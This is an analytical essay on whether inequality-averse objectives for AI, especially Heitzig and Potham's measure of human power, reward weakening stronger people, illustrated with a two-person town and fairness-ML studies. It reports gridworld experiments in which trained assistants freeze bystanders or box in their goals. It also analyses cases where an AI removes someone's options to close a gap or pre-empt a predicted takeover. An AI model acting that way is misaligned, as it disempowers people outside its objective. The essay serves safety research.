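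Amiel and Cowell derive a general condition that a score combining the mean with an inequality index must meet if it is never to fall when only the strongest person gains. For the Gini in a large population, a 1% rise in the mean must make up for a fall of more than 1% in equality, measured as 1 − Gini, because such a gain lowers equality by almost the same percentage as it raises the mean. Dividing the mean by 1 + Gini meets the condition, but multiplying it by (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini), as two economists had proposed, does not. When the highest of three incomes rises from 4,500 to 4,600 and the others stay at 4,000 and 3,500, the economists' score falls from 3,579 to 3,572. With only two people, this score never falls when the richer one gains, so a test on Ada and Ben would not reveal the fault.

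They also warn that the scale of the index matters. Squaring the Gini doesn't change which of two outcomes is more equal, but at the town's starting position it raises from 2 to 4.5 the weight at which Ada's derivative turns negative. So a designer can't assume that a weight that is safe with one version of an index is safe with another.

### Scores that start with the weakest

Maximin gives the start and change A the same score, 2, because Ben has 2 bits in both. The derivative with respect to Ada's power is zero as long as she has more than Ben, whether she has 3 bits or 30. If those are the only two options and the AI breaks ties at random, it will choose A half the time. If A also saves a little money and the objective rewards that at all, the AI will choose A every time.

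Maximin also violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, because it fails to reward some transfers of power from stronger people to weaker ones. In a town with three residents, moving a little power from the strongest to the middle one doesn't raise the score, because the weakest resident's power stays the same.

Many people's judgements still come close to maximin. When Gates and colleagues asked participants to choose drinks for the two guests, maximin explained their choices best. The choices were also consistent with maximizing the total and, to a lesser extent, with reducing the gap. In most choices one drink was best on several measures, so the experimenters needed a statistical model to tell the measures apart. These judgements were about who enjoys a drink, so they are only weak evidence about how people would want an AI to share out power.

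Leximin breaks the tie. Ben has 2 bits both before and after change A, so leximin compares Ada's power next and rejects the change because she falls from 10 bits to 2. It also rejects change C, because Ben drops to 1 bit. Leximin has no derivative, but it is still monotone, because when one person gains and nobody loses, the list of everyone's power, ordered from weakest to strongest, always improves at the first place where it changes.

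Leximin ranks change B as an improvement because Ben rises to 3 bits. If a slightly more reliable bakery van raised Ben's power from 2 bits to only 2.01, leximin would still rank the change as an improvement, even if Ada fell from 10 bits to 2.01 and 998 other residents fell with her. It rules out pure levelling down but sets no limit on how much power a leaky transfer may lose.

### Relative and absolute inequality

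The variance and the Gini disagree about what happens to inequality when everybody loses power together.

| | Gini | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Start (10, 2) | 0.33 | 16 |
| Halve each person's bits (5, 1) | 0.33 | 4 |
| Take one bit from each person (9, 1) | 0.40 | 16 |

The Gini is a relative index, which stays the same when everyone's amount changes by the same percentage. The variance is an absolute index, which stays the same when everyone gains or loses the same amount. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* (Ebert 1997) sets out both ideas and an intermediate one. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm called relative measures "rightist" and absolute measures "leftist". He recalled the French settlement of 1968, which raised all pay by 13% after a general strike. Many of the lowest paid felt cheated, because the same percentage gave higher earners more money.

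An absolute measure can also seem wrong. Developing Economics' *unequal inequalities revisited* (2017) describes two people, one with nothing and one with a million dollars. If each receives a million more, the absolute gap stays the same, but most people would say inequality has fallen. According to Ebert, questionnaires have found no view that everyone accepts, and a person's view may depend on whether the incomes are high or low. A designer who picks an index is therefore making a value judgement.

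The choice of inequality index affects which shared losses can raise a score. Under mean − λ × variance, taking one bit from each person always lowers the score by one point, because the variance doesn't change. Halving each person's bits cuts the mean from 6 to 3 and the variance from 16 to 4, so it raises the score if λ exceeds 0.25.

Under mean × (1 − λ × Gini), halving everyone's bits halves the score, which lowers it if it is positive. But if λ is above 3, the starting score is negative, so halving it raises it toward zero, and the AI would be rewarded for weakening both Ada and Ben.

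Cowell and Flachaire (2018) point out that many relative indices have the mean in the denominator, so an index can also fall when one person moves away from equality and no one else's power changes. Suppose a third resident with 7 bits joins Ada and Ben, who still have 10 and 2. The newcomer is already above the mean, but gaining an eighth bit lowers the Gini from 0.28 to 0.27, because the mean rises while the differences between the three people still add up to 16. An AI that cared only about the Gini would have a reason to weaken Ada but not the newcomer.

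The economist Anthony Atkinson derived his index from an explicit judgement about welfare. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that he used the "equally distributed equivalent", the amount that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Atkinson's index is the percentage by which this amount falls short of the mean. In one version, the equivalent is the geometric mean, which for Ada and Ben is √(10 × 2) = 4.47 bits, about 25% below their average of 6.

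Multiplying the mean by 1 − Atkinson's index gives 4.47 again, a score that rises whenever Ada or Ben gains. It is also higher than the scores of 2, 3 and 1 for changes A, B and C. Kolm's absolute index works similarly, but it measures the shortfall as an amount, so the designer subtracts it from the mean. Both formulas combine the index with an absolute term of the right size, as long as the designer doesn't then increase the weight on the index.

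The geometric mean is zero whenever anyone has 0 bits of power. If Ben had 0 bits, the AI could therefore take all of Ada's power without lowering the score. This is a serious fault in an objective meant to protect people who have lost nearly everything.

### Bits or options

Whether a shared loss looks equalising also depends on the unit used to measure power. Suppose the AI halves everyone's options, leaving Ada with 512 instead of 1,024 and Ben with 2 instead of 4. The gap between them shrinks from 1,020 options to 510, but measured in bits it stays at 8, because each of them has lost one bit.

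| | Before | After everyone's options are halved |
|---|---|---|
| Gini, in bits | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Gini, in options | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Variance, in bits | 16 | 16 |
| Variance, in options | 260,100 | 65,025 |

The same loss increases inequality under the first measure, leaves it unchanged under the next two, and reduces it by three quarters under the last. All four measures are arithmetically sound, and a designer who chooses the variance still has to decide whether to measure power in bits or options.

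Heitzig and Potham use this link between the units to choose their formula, which is exponential and also monotone. It takes an absolute view of inequality in bits (leftist, in Kolm's terms), which they note is the same as a relative view in options (rightist). They also require that the score's ranking of outcomes stay the same when a delay reduces all of everyone's chances by the same factor. If each chance falls to about 71% of what it was, its square halves, and everyone loses one bit. The ranking therefore has to stay the same when everyone loses an equal number of bits.

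Converting a monotone score from bits to options can't make it reward levelling down, because a person with more bits always has more options. But applying the same formula to options instead of bits can change what it rewards. Ada is 510 above the mean when power is measured in options, so mean − λ × variance rewards weakening her once λ exceeds about 0.001, compared with 0.125 in bits. With λ at 0.002, halving everyone's options would raise the score from about −6 to 127. If the formula used bits, the same loss would lower the score by one point whatever the value of λ.

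## What trained systems have done under equality constraints

Even if a formula rewards levelling down, a system trained on it may never level down, because it may find an easier way to raise its score. The closest evidence of what happens in practice comes from classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as patients at high or low risk of cancer. Researchers have trained classifiers for years to treat groups of people equally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that the usual methods often achieve this partly by making the system worse for the group it served better.

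### Equal recall at the lowest cost

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Its recall, the share of future cancers that it flags, is lower for Black patients than for white patients. Missing a cancer does much more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, so the developers flag some Black patients whom the system had narrowly classified as low-risk. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

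If the developers then insist on equal recall, they can close the rest of the gap by flagging still more Black patients or by no longer flagging some white patients. Standard methods pick whichever combination keeps accuracy highest, where accuracy is the share of all patients that the system labels correctly. The example has no figures, but invented ones show how this works. Suppose that 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and that the system flags 80 of them among the white patients and 60 among the Black patients. The developers can change the labels of these borderline patients:

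| Change | Cancers caught | False alarms | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 25 more Black patients | +10 | +15 | 5 |
| Flag another 50 Black patients | +10 | +40 | 30 |
| Stop flagging 16 white patients | −10 | −6 | 4 |
| Stop flagging another 12 white patients | −10 | −2 | 8 |

Three combinations make recall equal. The last row of the next table leaves a gap.

| Outcome | Recall, Black patients | Recall, white patients | Cancers missed | Extra errors |
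|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 80% | 60 | 0 |
| Lower white recall | 60% | 60% | 80 | 12 |
| Meet in the middle | 70% | 70% | 60 | 9 |
| Raise Black recall all the way | 80% | 80% | 40 | 35 |
| Raise Black recall halfway, change nothing else | 70% | 80% | 50 | 5 |

Raising recall for the group where it is lower and reducing it for the other group equalizes recall with the least loss of accuracy, so a method that maximizes accuracy under that constraint will do both. Ten more Black patients get an early warning and ten white patients lose theirs, so the system misses as many cancers as before. The Black patients would have gained just as much if no white patients had lost their warnings.

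Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with losses of this kind, which have no causal link to anyone else's gain. Change B in the town also includes such losses. Ben gained a bit because he got the road past the bakery, but Ada's loss of the other six decisions did nothing for him. If the AI had given him the road and changed nothing else, Ada would have 9 bits and Ben 3. A leaky transfer can therefore contain a good deal of pure levelling down. A designer can look for it by asking which losses were necessary for the gain.

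The result does not depend on the invented numbers. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that, for classifiers whose confidence scores match how often they are right, the most accurate way to equalise the groups is to raise the worse-served group's rate and lower the better-served group's. Changing borderline labels in both groups loses little accuracy, while raising the lower rate to match the higher one means changing labels with higher confidence scores.

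They also ran tutorial code from two widely used fairness toolkits. They tested the first, Fairlearn, on the Adult dataset, which contains census records for predicting who has a high income. In separate runs, they equalised the selection rate (the share of people who get a positive decision), recall, and the share of negative cases that the classifier identifies correctly. Each time, the rate rose for the group that started lower and fell for the other group, which was men in the first two runs and women in the third. A method from the second toolkit, IBM's AI Fairness 360, produced the same pattern on German credit data.

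For the Fairlearn runs, Mittelstadt and colleagues let the classifier's decision tree grow to a depth of 10 instead of 4 so that it could treat the groups differently. The runs therefore show that levelling down can occur with ordinary tools, but not how often it does. They also don't show whether the losses were avoidable, which the researchers tested separately. Developers usually report only the gap between the groups, so a reader of their results can't tell who gained or lost.

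### Raising the lower rate

They propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, which is the same idea as a floor under each person's power. Lowering the better-served group's rate then doesn't help meet the requirement. With the invented figures, the developers meet a minimum recall of 70% by flagging 25 more Black patients. This causes 5 extra errors instead of 9, and the system misses 50 cancers instead of 60. Raising the minimum to 80% would make recall equal but cause 35 extra errors.

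Mittelstadt and colleagues adjusted the threshold for a positive decision separately for men and women in the Adult data. As they pushed the selection rates closer to equal, the men's rate kept falling. When they instead raised a minimum selection rate, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. They could also raise the women's rate to its level under equal selection without changing the men's selection rate or accuracy. They measured these results on the same data they used to set the thresholds, to avoid the noise that new data would add, so the results are better evidence of the mechanism than of performance on new data.

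A minimum selection rate can be set too high. A classifier that selects everybody satisfies any minimum, but on the Adult data it would be wrong about more than three quarters of people.

The remedy also works best when there is enough for everyone. If the clinic can do the extra scan, flagging one more Black patient takes nothing from a white patient. But if an employer has 100 jobs to fill, selecting more women means selecting fewer men. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that classifiers typically have no information about such limits. Human power includes both kinds of case. Ben can gain a decision about his own shop without taking any power from Ada, but they can't both have the final say over the road.

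Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some settings. Benton County in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences after opponents sued to stop it from marrying same-sex couples. Members of the gay and lesbian community took the decision as support, because the county meant it as a temporary step towards extending marriage to everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise lower a model's accuracy for the group it serves best, to stop a company from deploying it before it works for others. Change A differs from both cases because the AI freezes Ada's valves and funds permanently and has no plan to give Ben anything.

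### When every group loses

The worse-served group gains in the cancer example, but Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness methods for image classifiers often made every group worse off, including the group they were supposed to help. In one experiment, they trained neural networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and compared people whom the dataset labels male with everyone else. They added a penalty to the training objective for the difference in recall between the two groups, and varied its strength. As the difference shrank, both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group fell, as in change C.

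To explain the result, they divide a classifier's errors into three parts. Noise (N) comes from disagreement about the right label, bias (B) is what the classifier gets wrong because it can't fit the data, and variance (V) is the additional error from having learned from one limited set of examples. For groups 1 and 2, the gap in errors is then

gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

A simple classifier makes many mistakes even on its training data. Noise and bias account for most of the gap, so developers can measure it during training and shift errors from one group to the other. A large neural network, by contrast, can fit its training images almost perfectly, even if someone has assigned the labels at random. Image datasets usually record only one label per picture, so noise disappears from the calculation as well. That leaves

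gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

This gap appears only on new images. During training, the network makes almost no errors for either group, so the penalty has no gap to reduce.

The gap on new images can still shrink if the network gets worse. For example, if recall is 95% for one group and 85% for the other, replacing a fifth of the network's answers with coin tosses lowers recall to 86% and 78%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 8, although both groups are worse off. Replacing all the answers with coin tosses lowers recall to 50% for both groups and eliminates the gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some fairness penalties may work in a similar way, by adding noise to training.

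The derivative test would not detect this problem. On the training data, a network with no errors and no gap scores best under the penalty, so the objective does not reward serving anybody badly. The deterioration is a side effect that looks like success to developers who check only the gap. Something similar could happen with a score for power, because an AI must calculate it in its own model of the world. If that model left out some of Ben's difficulties, even a sound formula would not ensure that he was better off in the real town.

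Zietlow and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy for the worst-served group rather than its recall alone, because a classifier can get perfect recall by answering yes every time. They also propose a method that uses images the network has not trained on to find the group it serves worst, then generates more training pictures for that group. In their tests on CelebA, it was the only method that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups. The extra pictures give the network more to learn from, so it doesn't have to move errors from one group to another.

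All these experiments concern accuracy, which is only loosely related to power. A missed cancer may well take away most of a patient's future options, but a classifier can't lock a door or take over a water valve. A classifier also serves groups, and a group's average can rise while some of its members do worse.

### Assistants and bystanders

In Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds by Yang and colleagues, an AI assistant changes what simulated people can do. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals, and the assistant serves only the user.

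Their measure, empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world a few steps later. This is how much knowing the actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the result. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors. If the doors lead to different rooms, knowing the choice tells the observer where the person will end up, so the person has 1 bit of empowerment. If both doors lead to the same room, the person has 0 bits. If the doors lead to different rooms, but each leads to the other door's room one time in four, the person has about 0.19 bits.

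Heitzig and Potham's formula gives almost the same result in that last case, 0.17 bits, because the two squared chances add up to 1.125. The measures can diverge when people make mistakes. In its original form, empowerment is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce, so it ignores human error. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI that maximized it would offer people as many options as possible, even if there were too many for anyone to handle. Yang and colleagues use the mutual information for a given way of acting rather than the highest possible value.

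They estimate it by simulating each possible first move many times, letting everybody move at random after that, and recording where the person is after three steps. The estimate therefore depends on the walls, the boxes and where everyone stands, but not on how the assistant would respond to the person.

They say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over a run is lower than it would be with a reference assistant that acts at random. If the total is 30 bits with the random assistant and 24 with the trained one, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander by 6 bits.

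Whether a bystander counts as disempowered can depend on the reference assistant. In some layouts the bystander starts in a corner with a box blocking the way out. The trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user, whereas a random assistant may move it. Compared with the random assistant, the trained one then counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander has lost nothing they had at the start. An assistant that did nothing would be a more lenient reference.

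The table shows the share of layouts in which each of Yang and colleagues' two trained assistants disempowered the bystander, broken down by the abilities the assistant had learned. There were 100 layouts for each set of abilities, and the standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Guessing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
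| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only the boxes beside it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues think the goal-guessing assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant already assumes in its calculations that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to stop those movements. These percentages don't measure how much influence the bystanders lost.

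Some of the harm was almost accidental. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them crowded the bystander's goal with boxes, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow passage and stayed in the gap until the user came that way.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such harm adds up. Suppose a trained assistant makes ten more moves than the reference assistant that help the user at the bystander's expense, and each leaves the bystander 0.3 bits worse off. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most 2 bits, the bystander must end up worse off. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another, since the result depends on how often the assistant makes such moves.

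None of these assistants was told to make people equal. They disempowered bystanders because their goal of serving the user did not include bystanders, so the experiment is evidence about what happens to people who are left out of an AI's objective. It does not show that an AI will weaken powerful people to close a gap in power.

The follow-up in which the assistant raised the sum of both people's empowerment bears more directly on that question. In its 110 layouts, the user and the bystander had to pick up a key before entering their goals. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, this assistant helped the bystander reach goals significantly more often and the user significantly less often. That looks like a trade between the two people. A sum is monotone, so it never rewards weakening the user when the bystander gains nothing.

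But the bystander's empowerment did not change significantly in 48% of the 106 layouts where the first assistant had done harm, and Yang and colleagues report the user's losses only for all 106 together. In some layouts, the user may have lost empowerment while the bystander gained none. Imperfect training would probably be the cause, since the objective doesn't reward that outcome. The sum also doesn't depend on how evenly the two people share their empowerment, so the follow-up can't show what a penalty on inequality would do.

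### One simulated person

Heitzig and Potham used an inequality-averse objective in their locked-door experiment. They set the inequality aversion parameter (ξ), which controls how much more the weakest people count, to 1. The robot treated every open cell as a place the simulated person might want to reach. It first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, then learned how to raise the person's long-term power.

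The gridworld had only one person, so at any given moment the formula ranks situations by how many bits of power that person has, whatever positive value ξ takes. The runs therefore provide no evidence about levelling down. Testing for it would require at least two people with unequal power and a robot that could lock doors as well as open them.

Heitzig and Potham did analyse a two-person case theoretically, in which a robot divides a fixed amount of resources between the two people. It generally chooses an equal split unless power rises very steeply with resources. This shows that the objective favours equality when there are resources to share. But because the robot hands out the whole amount, it cannot make people equal by destroying some of it. In their 2026 paper, they leave empirical validation to a companion paper and describe an assessment in large environments with real human subjects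 as "crucially needed".

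## Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse measure of human power

With so little experimental evidence, the formula is the best guide to how an AI following Heitzig and Potham's objective would treat Ada and Ben. Changes A and C never increase the formula's value. Change B, in which Ada loses seven bits so that Ben can gain one, increases it slightly, and protecting the weakest people more strongly makes such trades easier to justify.

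The objective has four layers, and the AI calculates each from the one above it:

| | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| C | One person's chance of attaining one goal | 1 if the goal already holds, otherwise the average C at the next step, discounted for delay |
| I | One person's power now, in bits | log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …) |
| P | Everyone's power now | −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …) |
| L | Everyone's power over the whole future | −log₂ of the expected value of (discounted sum of 2^(−ηP))^ρ |

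### From one goal to one person

Suppose Ben wants the road open. He can ask Ada today and, if she refuses, once more tomorrow, and she agrees half the time. Without a discount, his chance of success would be 75%. If each day's delay lowers the value of success by 1%, C is 0.74. Heitzig and Potham's axioms for C also allow other formulas, and they say they chose the simplest.

Their axioms for I are stricter. Under one of them, a person's power increases when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Between people they want the opposite, with power moving to whoever has less.

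Heitzig and Potham defend the exponent 2 by symmetry. If Ben has complete control over which of four outcomes occurs, he has 2 bits of power. If pure luck decides instead, each C is 1/4, the squares add up to 1/4, and the formula gives −2 bits. Only the exponent 2 puts these two cases equally far from zero. The symmetry is neat, but it is hardly a moral reason to value reliability by exactly that amount.

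### Why P has this form

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham reached almost the same aggregate by choosing functions with convenient properties. In 2026 they turned most of those properties into axioms and proved that only one family of formulas satisfies them. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. P depends only on how much power each person has, treats everyone alike, and rises whenever anyone gains. If someone has equal power in two situations, that person's level has no effect on which situation ranks higher. A score like this must work by giving each person's power a value, adding up the values, and converting the total into a score.
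2. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Heitzig and Potham call this "disempowerment focus". It means that the value of a person's power approaches zero as the power grows, and is negative before that.
3. Under delay invariance, a delay that affects everyone alike must not change the ranking, and only three kinds of value pass that test. The value can be the number of bits itself, or it can be 2^(ξI), which grows ever faster, or −2^(−ξI), which levels off.
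4. The Pigou–Dalton principle rules out the first two. Adding up bits is indifferent to a transfer from Ada to Ben, and 2^(ξI) favours a transfer from Ben to Ada. Heitzig and Potham also offer a substitute for this principle, "limited trade-off", under which one person's loss can be too large for any gain by an equally powerful person to make up.

A last axiom, that one person's power from independent decisions adds up, produces the logarithm in front.

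Step 4 is unnecessary, because bits and 2^(ξI) both grow without limit and so cannot approach zero as step 2 requires. Anyone who accepts the first three steps has already accepted inequality aversion. A critic who finds the formula too egalitarian would have to reject an earlier assumption, and delay invariance and disempowerment focus seem the easiest to question.

The axioms don't determine how large ξ, the inequality aversion parameter, should be. The 2025 paper sets it to 1, while the 2026 paper allows any positive number.

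### Scoring the four changes

When ξ is 1, the quantity 2^(−ξI) is one divided by the person's number of options. The AI tries to make the sum of these fractions small.

| | Ada's fraction | Ben's fraction | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/1,024 | 1/4 | 0.251 | 1.994 |
| Change A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change B | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Change C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

Change D scores 2, like change B, because P counts only people.

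P is monotone. When one person gains power and everyone else's power stays the same, that person's fraction shrinks, so the sum falls and P rises. This holds for any positive ξ and any number of people. Pure levelling down enlarges at least one fraction and shrinks none, and equal disempowerment enlarges every fraction, so both always lower P.

The derivative test gives the same answer. Each person's derivative is ξ times their share of the sum, so it is always positive. But at the start Ada's share is only 0.4%, so her derivative is 0.004 and Ben's is 0.996. Cancelling one of Ada's decisions lowers P by less than 0.006, so even a small reward for saving money could outweigh that loss.

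Monotonicity also protects power rather than options, and when a menu is long, removing options can increase power. At one level of reliability in Heitzig and Potham's model (a rationality setting of 5), a person would have 4.0 bits of power with a menu of 1,024 items and 5.2 bits with a menu of 147. An AI that modelled Ada this way could remove 877 of her options and record an increase in her power. That might help someone who is overwhelmed, but it would be a serious wrong if the model had underestimated Ada.

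### How much Ada can lose

Change B beats the start by 0.006 points. Ada falls from 1,024 options to 8, and Ben rises from 4 to 8. Smaller gains for Ben can pay for smaller losses, though still large ones:

| Ada falls from 10 bits to | Ben must gain more than |
|---|---|
| 9 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 7 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 5 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 3 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 2 bits | 8 bits |

In the third row, Ada drops from 1,024 options to 32, and Ben needs to gain only the equivalent of about half an option to offset her loss. In the last row, Ben has to rise to 10 bits, so the two effectively trade places. If Ada fell noticeably below 2 bits, no gain for Ben could make up for it.

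The formula gives the AI a strong reason to avoid the waste if it can. If the AI gives Ben the road and takes nothing else from Ada, P is 2.98, almost a full point higher than under change B. B is the best choice under the formula only if the AI can't find anything less wasteful. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI with a poor model of the town might not find the better option.

The trades look milder between people with nearly equal power. Heitzig and Potham note that, when ξ is 1 and menus are long enough, giving one person two extra options is enough to make up for taking one from an equally powerful person. If the person who gains already has twice as many options as the person who loses, it takes five extra options.

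More generally, giving Ada and Ben *b* bits each scores higher than the starting position once *b* exceeds about 2 + 1/ξ. This threshold is just under 3 bits when ξ is 1 and falls towards 2 as ξ grows. A larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least, so it also lets the AI take more from Ada for the same gain to Ben.

### One person's last decision

Heitzig and Potham want to protect what they call a person's "last bit", the single yes-or-no decision that someone with almost no power still has. Their Corollary 4.1 says when nothing can make up for its loss. Suppose one person drops from 1 bit to 0, while *k* others, who also start with 1 bit, gain power. No gain for the others is large enough if

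*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

For example, suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each. Their fractions are both ½, so the sum is 1. If one person drops to 0 bits, their fraction rises to 1. The other person's fraction stays above zero however much power that person gains, so the sum is now greater than 1 and P has fallen.

With three people the sum starts at 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits, the sum is still below 1.5 when the other two people's fractions total less than ½, as they do once each has more than 2 bits. So at ξ = 1, a gain to one other person can't outweigh the loss of someone's last bit, but gains to two others can. The 2025 paper stated only the case of one other person, and gave it as the reason for setting ξ to 1.

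The protection also holds only if the others already have at least 1 bit. If someone has no decisions, then at ξ = 1 the AI can raise P by taking Ben's last decision and giving that person slightly more than Ben lost. P counts this as a small net gain because it treats people alike and the two have almost traded places.

ξ must be about 33 to protect one person's last bit against gains to all 8 billion people alive. The next table shows how raising ξ affects leaky transfers. Its third column covers Ada and Ben, and its fourth covers a town where 999 people have 10 bits and only Ben has 2.

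| ξ | Others whose gains can't outweigh a last bit | Equal split that beats the start, two people | Equal split that beats the start, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 2.99 bits | above 9.67 bits |
| 2 | 3 | above 2.50 bits | above 6.97 bits |
| 3 | 7 | above 2.33 bits | above 5.32 bits |
| 10 | 1,023 | above 2.10 bits | above 3.00 bits |
| 20 | about 1 million | above 2.05 bits | above 2.50 bits |
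| 33 | about 8.6 billion | above 2.03 bits | above 2.30 bits |

At ξ = 1, the 999 strong residents are fairly safe, because equalising the town counts as an improvement only if everyone ends up with more than about 816 options. At ξ = 33, it would count as an improvement for all 999 to fall from 1,024 options to 5 so that Ben could rise from 4 to 5. As ξ grows, the ranking approaches leximin, which permits this kind of trade without limit.

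So a designer can't fix the formula just by choosing ξ well. If ξ is low, modest gains for a handful of people can justify taking away someone else's last decision. Raising it lets a tiny gain for those with the least power justify enormous losses for those with more. Nobody has proposed a ξ of 33, but an AI whose decisions affected millions of people would need a value above 20 for the corollary to matter much.

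### Power over time

The AI acts on L, which extends P from a single moment to the whole future. L turns P at each step into a penalty, 2^(−ηP), and adds up the penalties, discounting later ones. The number η controls how much the worst periods count, and ρ, added in the 2026 paper, controls how strongly the AI avoids uncertainty about the total. If η, ρ and ξ are all 1, the penalty at each step is the sum of fractions from the town's table, which is 0.251 at the start and 1 after change C.

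A loss of power at some moment never raises L by itself, but L can rise if the loss leads to a later gain. For example, suppose the AI could give Ben a third decision permanently, but only by imposing change C on the town while it rebuilt the road. With a discount of 1% per day, this raises L if the rebuilding takes 15 days or less. Most residents would probably accept such temporary levelling down, as they accept roadworks.

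Levelling down to prevent a future danger is harder to judge. Suppose the AI predicts some chance that Ada will take Ben's two decisions for good, starting tomorrow, and change A would rule this out. Under change A, Ben has the same power tomorrow as he would if Ada left him alone. With the same settings, change A scores better on L if the predicted chance of a takeover is above about one third. A smaller step, such as cancelling only the decisions Ada could use against Ben, would score better still if the AI could identify them. The monotonicity of P therefore doesn't stop an AI from weakening someone because of what it predicts they will do.

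Heitzig and Potham analyse a related case with one person. A robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For a person with 100 options and a discount of 1% per step, the robot hands over the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot's aversion to inequality to make it even more reluctant to give someone the means of harming other people.

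### Maximizing softly

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to choose each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × the action's long-term score), so higher-scoring actions are more likely. At β = 0 the AI acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action. They want β to be finite because the AI's world model will contain errors, and because their formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power that full maximization could damage badly.

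Heitzig (2025), in *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, says that an AI that fully maximized P would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, relative to its world model and to this definition of power. The guarantee concerns humanity's aggregate power, so it doesn't cover Ada. The AI would still choose change B over leaving her alone if those were the only options. The 2025 paper lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the behaviours to expect, but the 2026 paper omits it from an otherwise similar list.

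Soft maximization has a cost of its own, since an AI that sometimes picks worse actions will sometimes level down, even though its score never rewards it. If the town's AI makes one choice between doing nothing and changes A, B and C, and ξ is 1, the probabilities are:

| β | Do nothing | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 18% | 36% | 9% |
| 5 | 49% | 2% | 50% | 0.05% |
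| 20 | 48% | under 0.0001% | 52% | practically zero |

The table also shows that the formula gives doing nothing and change B nearly equal probabilities, even at β = 20.

Repeated choices can make matters worse. Suppose the AI chooses every night between doing nothing and making change A permanent. In a single choice with β = 5, it would pick A about 3% of the time. But L depends on how the AI will act later. If the AI is likely to pick A within a few weeks anyway, it gains little by holding off tonight, so doing nothing scores only slightly higher than A. With β still at 5 and a nightly discount of 1%, the AI would have about a 49% chance of picking A each night. Heitzig and Potham used settings close to these in their locked-door experiment. Raising β to 20 lowers the nightly chance to about one in a million.

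Heitzig and Potham noticed a similar difficulty in an example where a robot opens boxes of switches, some of which would destroy the world. With any finite β, the robot has some chance of flipping one of those switches. They suggest calculating long-term scores with a low β, so that the robot allows for its own mistakes, and then acting with a higher one. That might keep the robot from opening dangerous boxes, but it would do little to help Ada. If the AI calculated with β at 5 and acted with β at 20, it would still pick change A 45% of the time, because expecting to make mistakes has already brought its scores for the two options close together.

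A much higher β would protect her from such slips, but it would also make the AI exploit errors in its model more fully. Which danger is greater depends on how good the model is. Designers could also keep permanent changes out of the AI's reach, which seems wise whatever the value of β. (Heitzig and Potham mention another use of the score, as a limit on an AI with some other task, for instance by requiring that aggregate human power never fall.)

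### The case for so much inequality aversion

Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially the level of inequality aversion and Corollary 4.1. They defend them on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights, an idea they take from the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, and that human disempowerment is their main worry. They also point out that the AI moves power from one person to another only when this raises aggregate power, and they leave open whether such transfers are undesirable.

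The appeal to minimal rights is strongest for someone about to lose their last decision. Even then it is only partly convincing, because people usually think a right holds however many others would benefit from violating it, while under the corollary the protection ends once enough people gain.

It works less well for change B, where Ben starts with two decisions and isn't about to lose either. Delay invariance makes the problem worse, because the ranking can't change when everyone gains the same number of bits, so the formula treats powerful people exactly as it treats weak ones. If Ada and Ben each had eight more bits, they would start with 18 and 10. Ben would then have as much power as Ada had originally, and nobody would be disempowered in any ordinary sense. The formula would still favour cutting Ada from 262,144 options to 2,048 so that Ben could go from 1,024 to 2,048.

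If disempowerment is the main worry, concern about a gap should presumably fade once everybody has plenty of power, but P can't express that. Delay invariance is meant to keep a uniform delay from changing what an AI does. That seems harmless for small delays, but less clearly so for a change that takes away most of what people can do, because losing one bit means something very different to a person with 2 bits than to a person with 18.

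### What the authors want others to test

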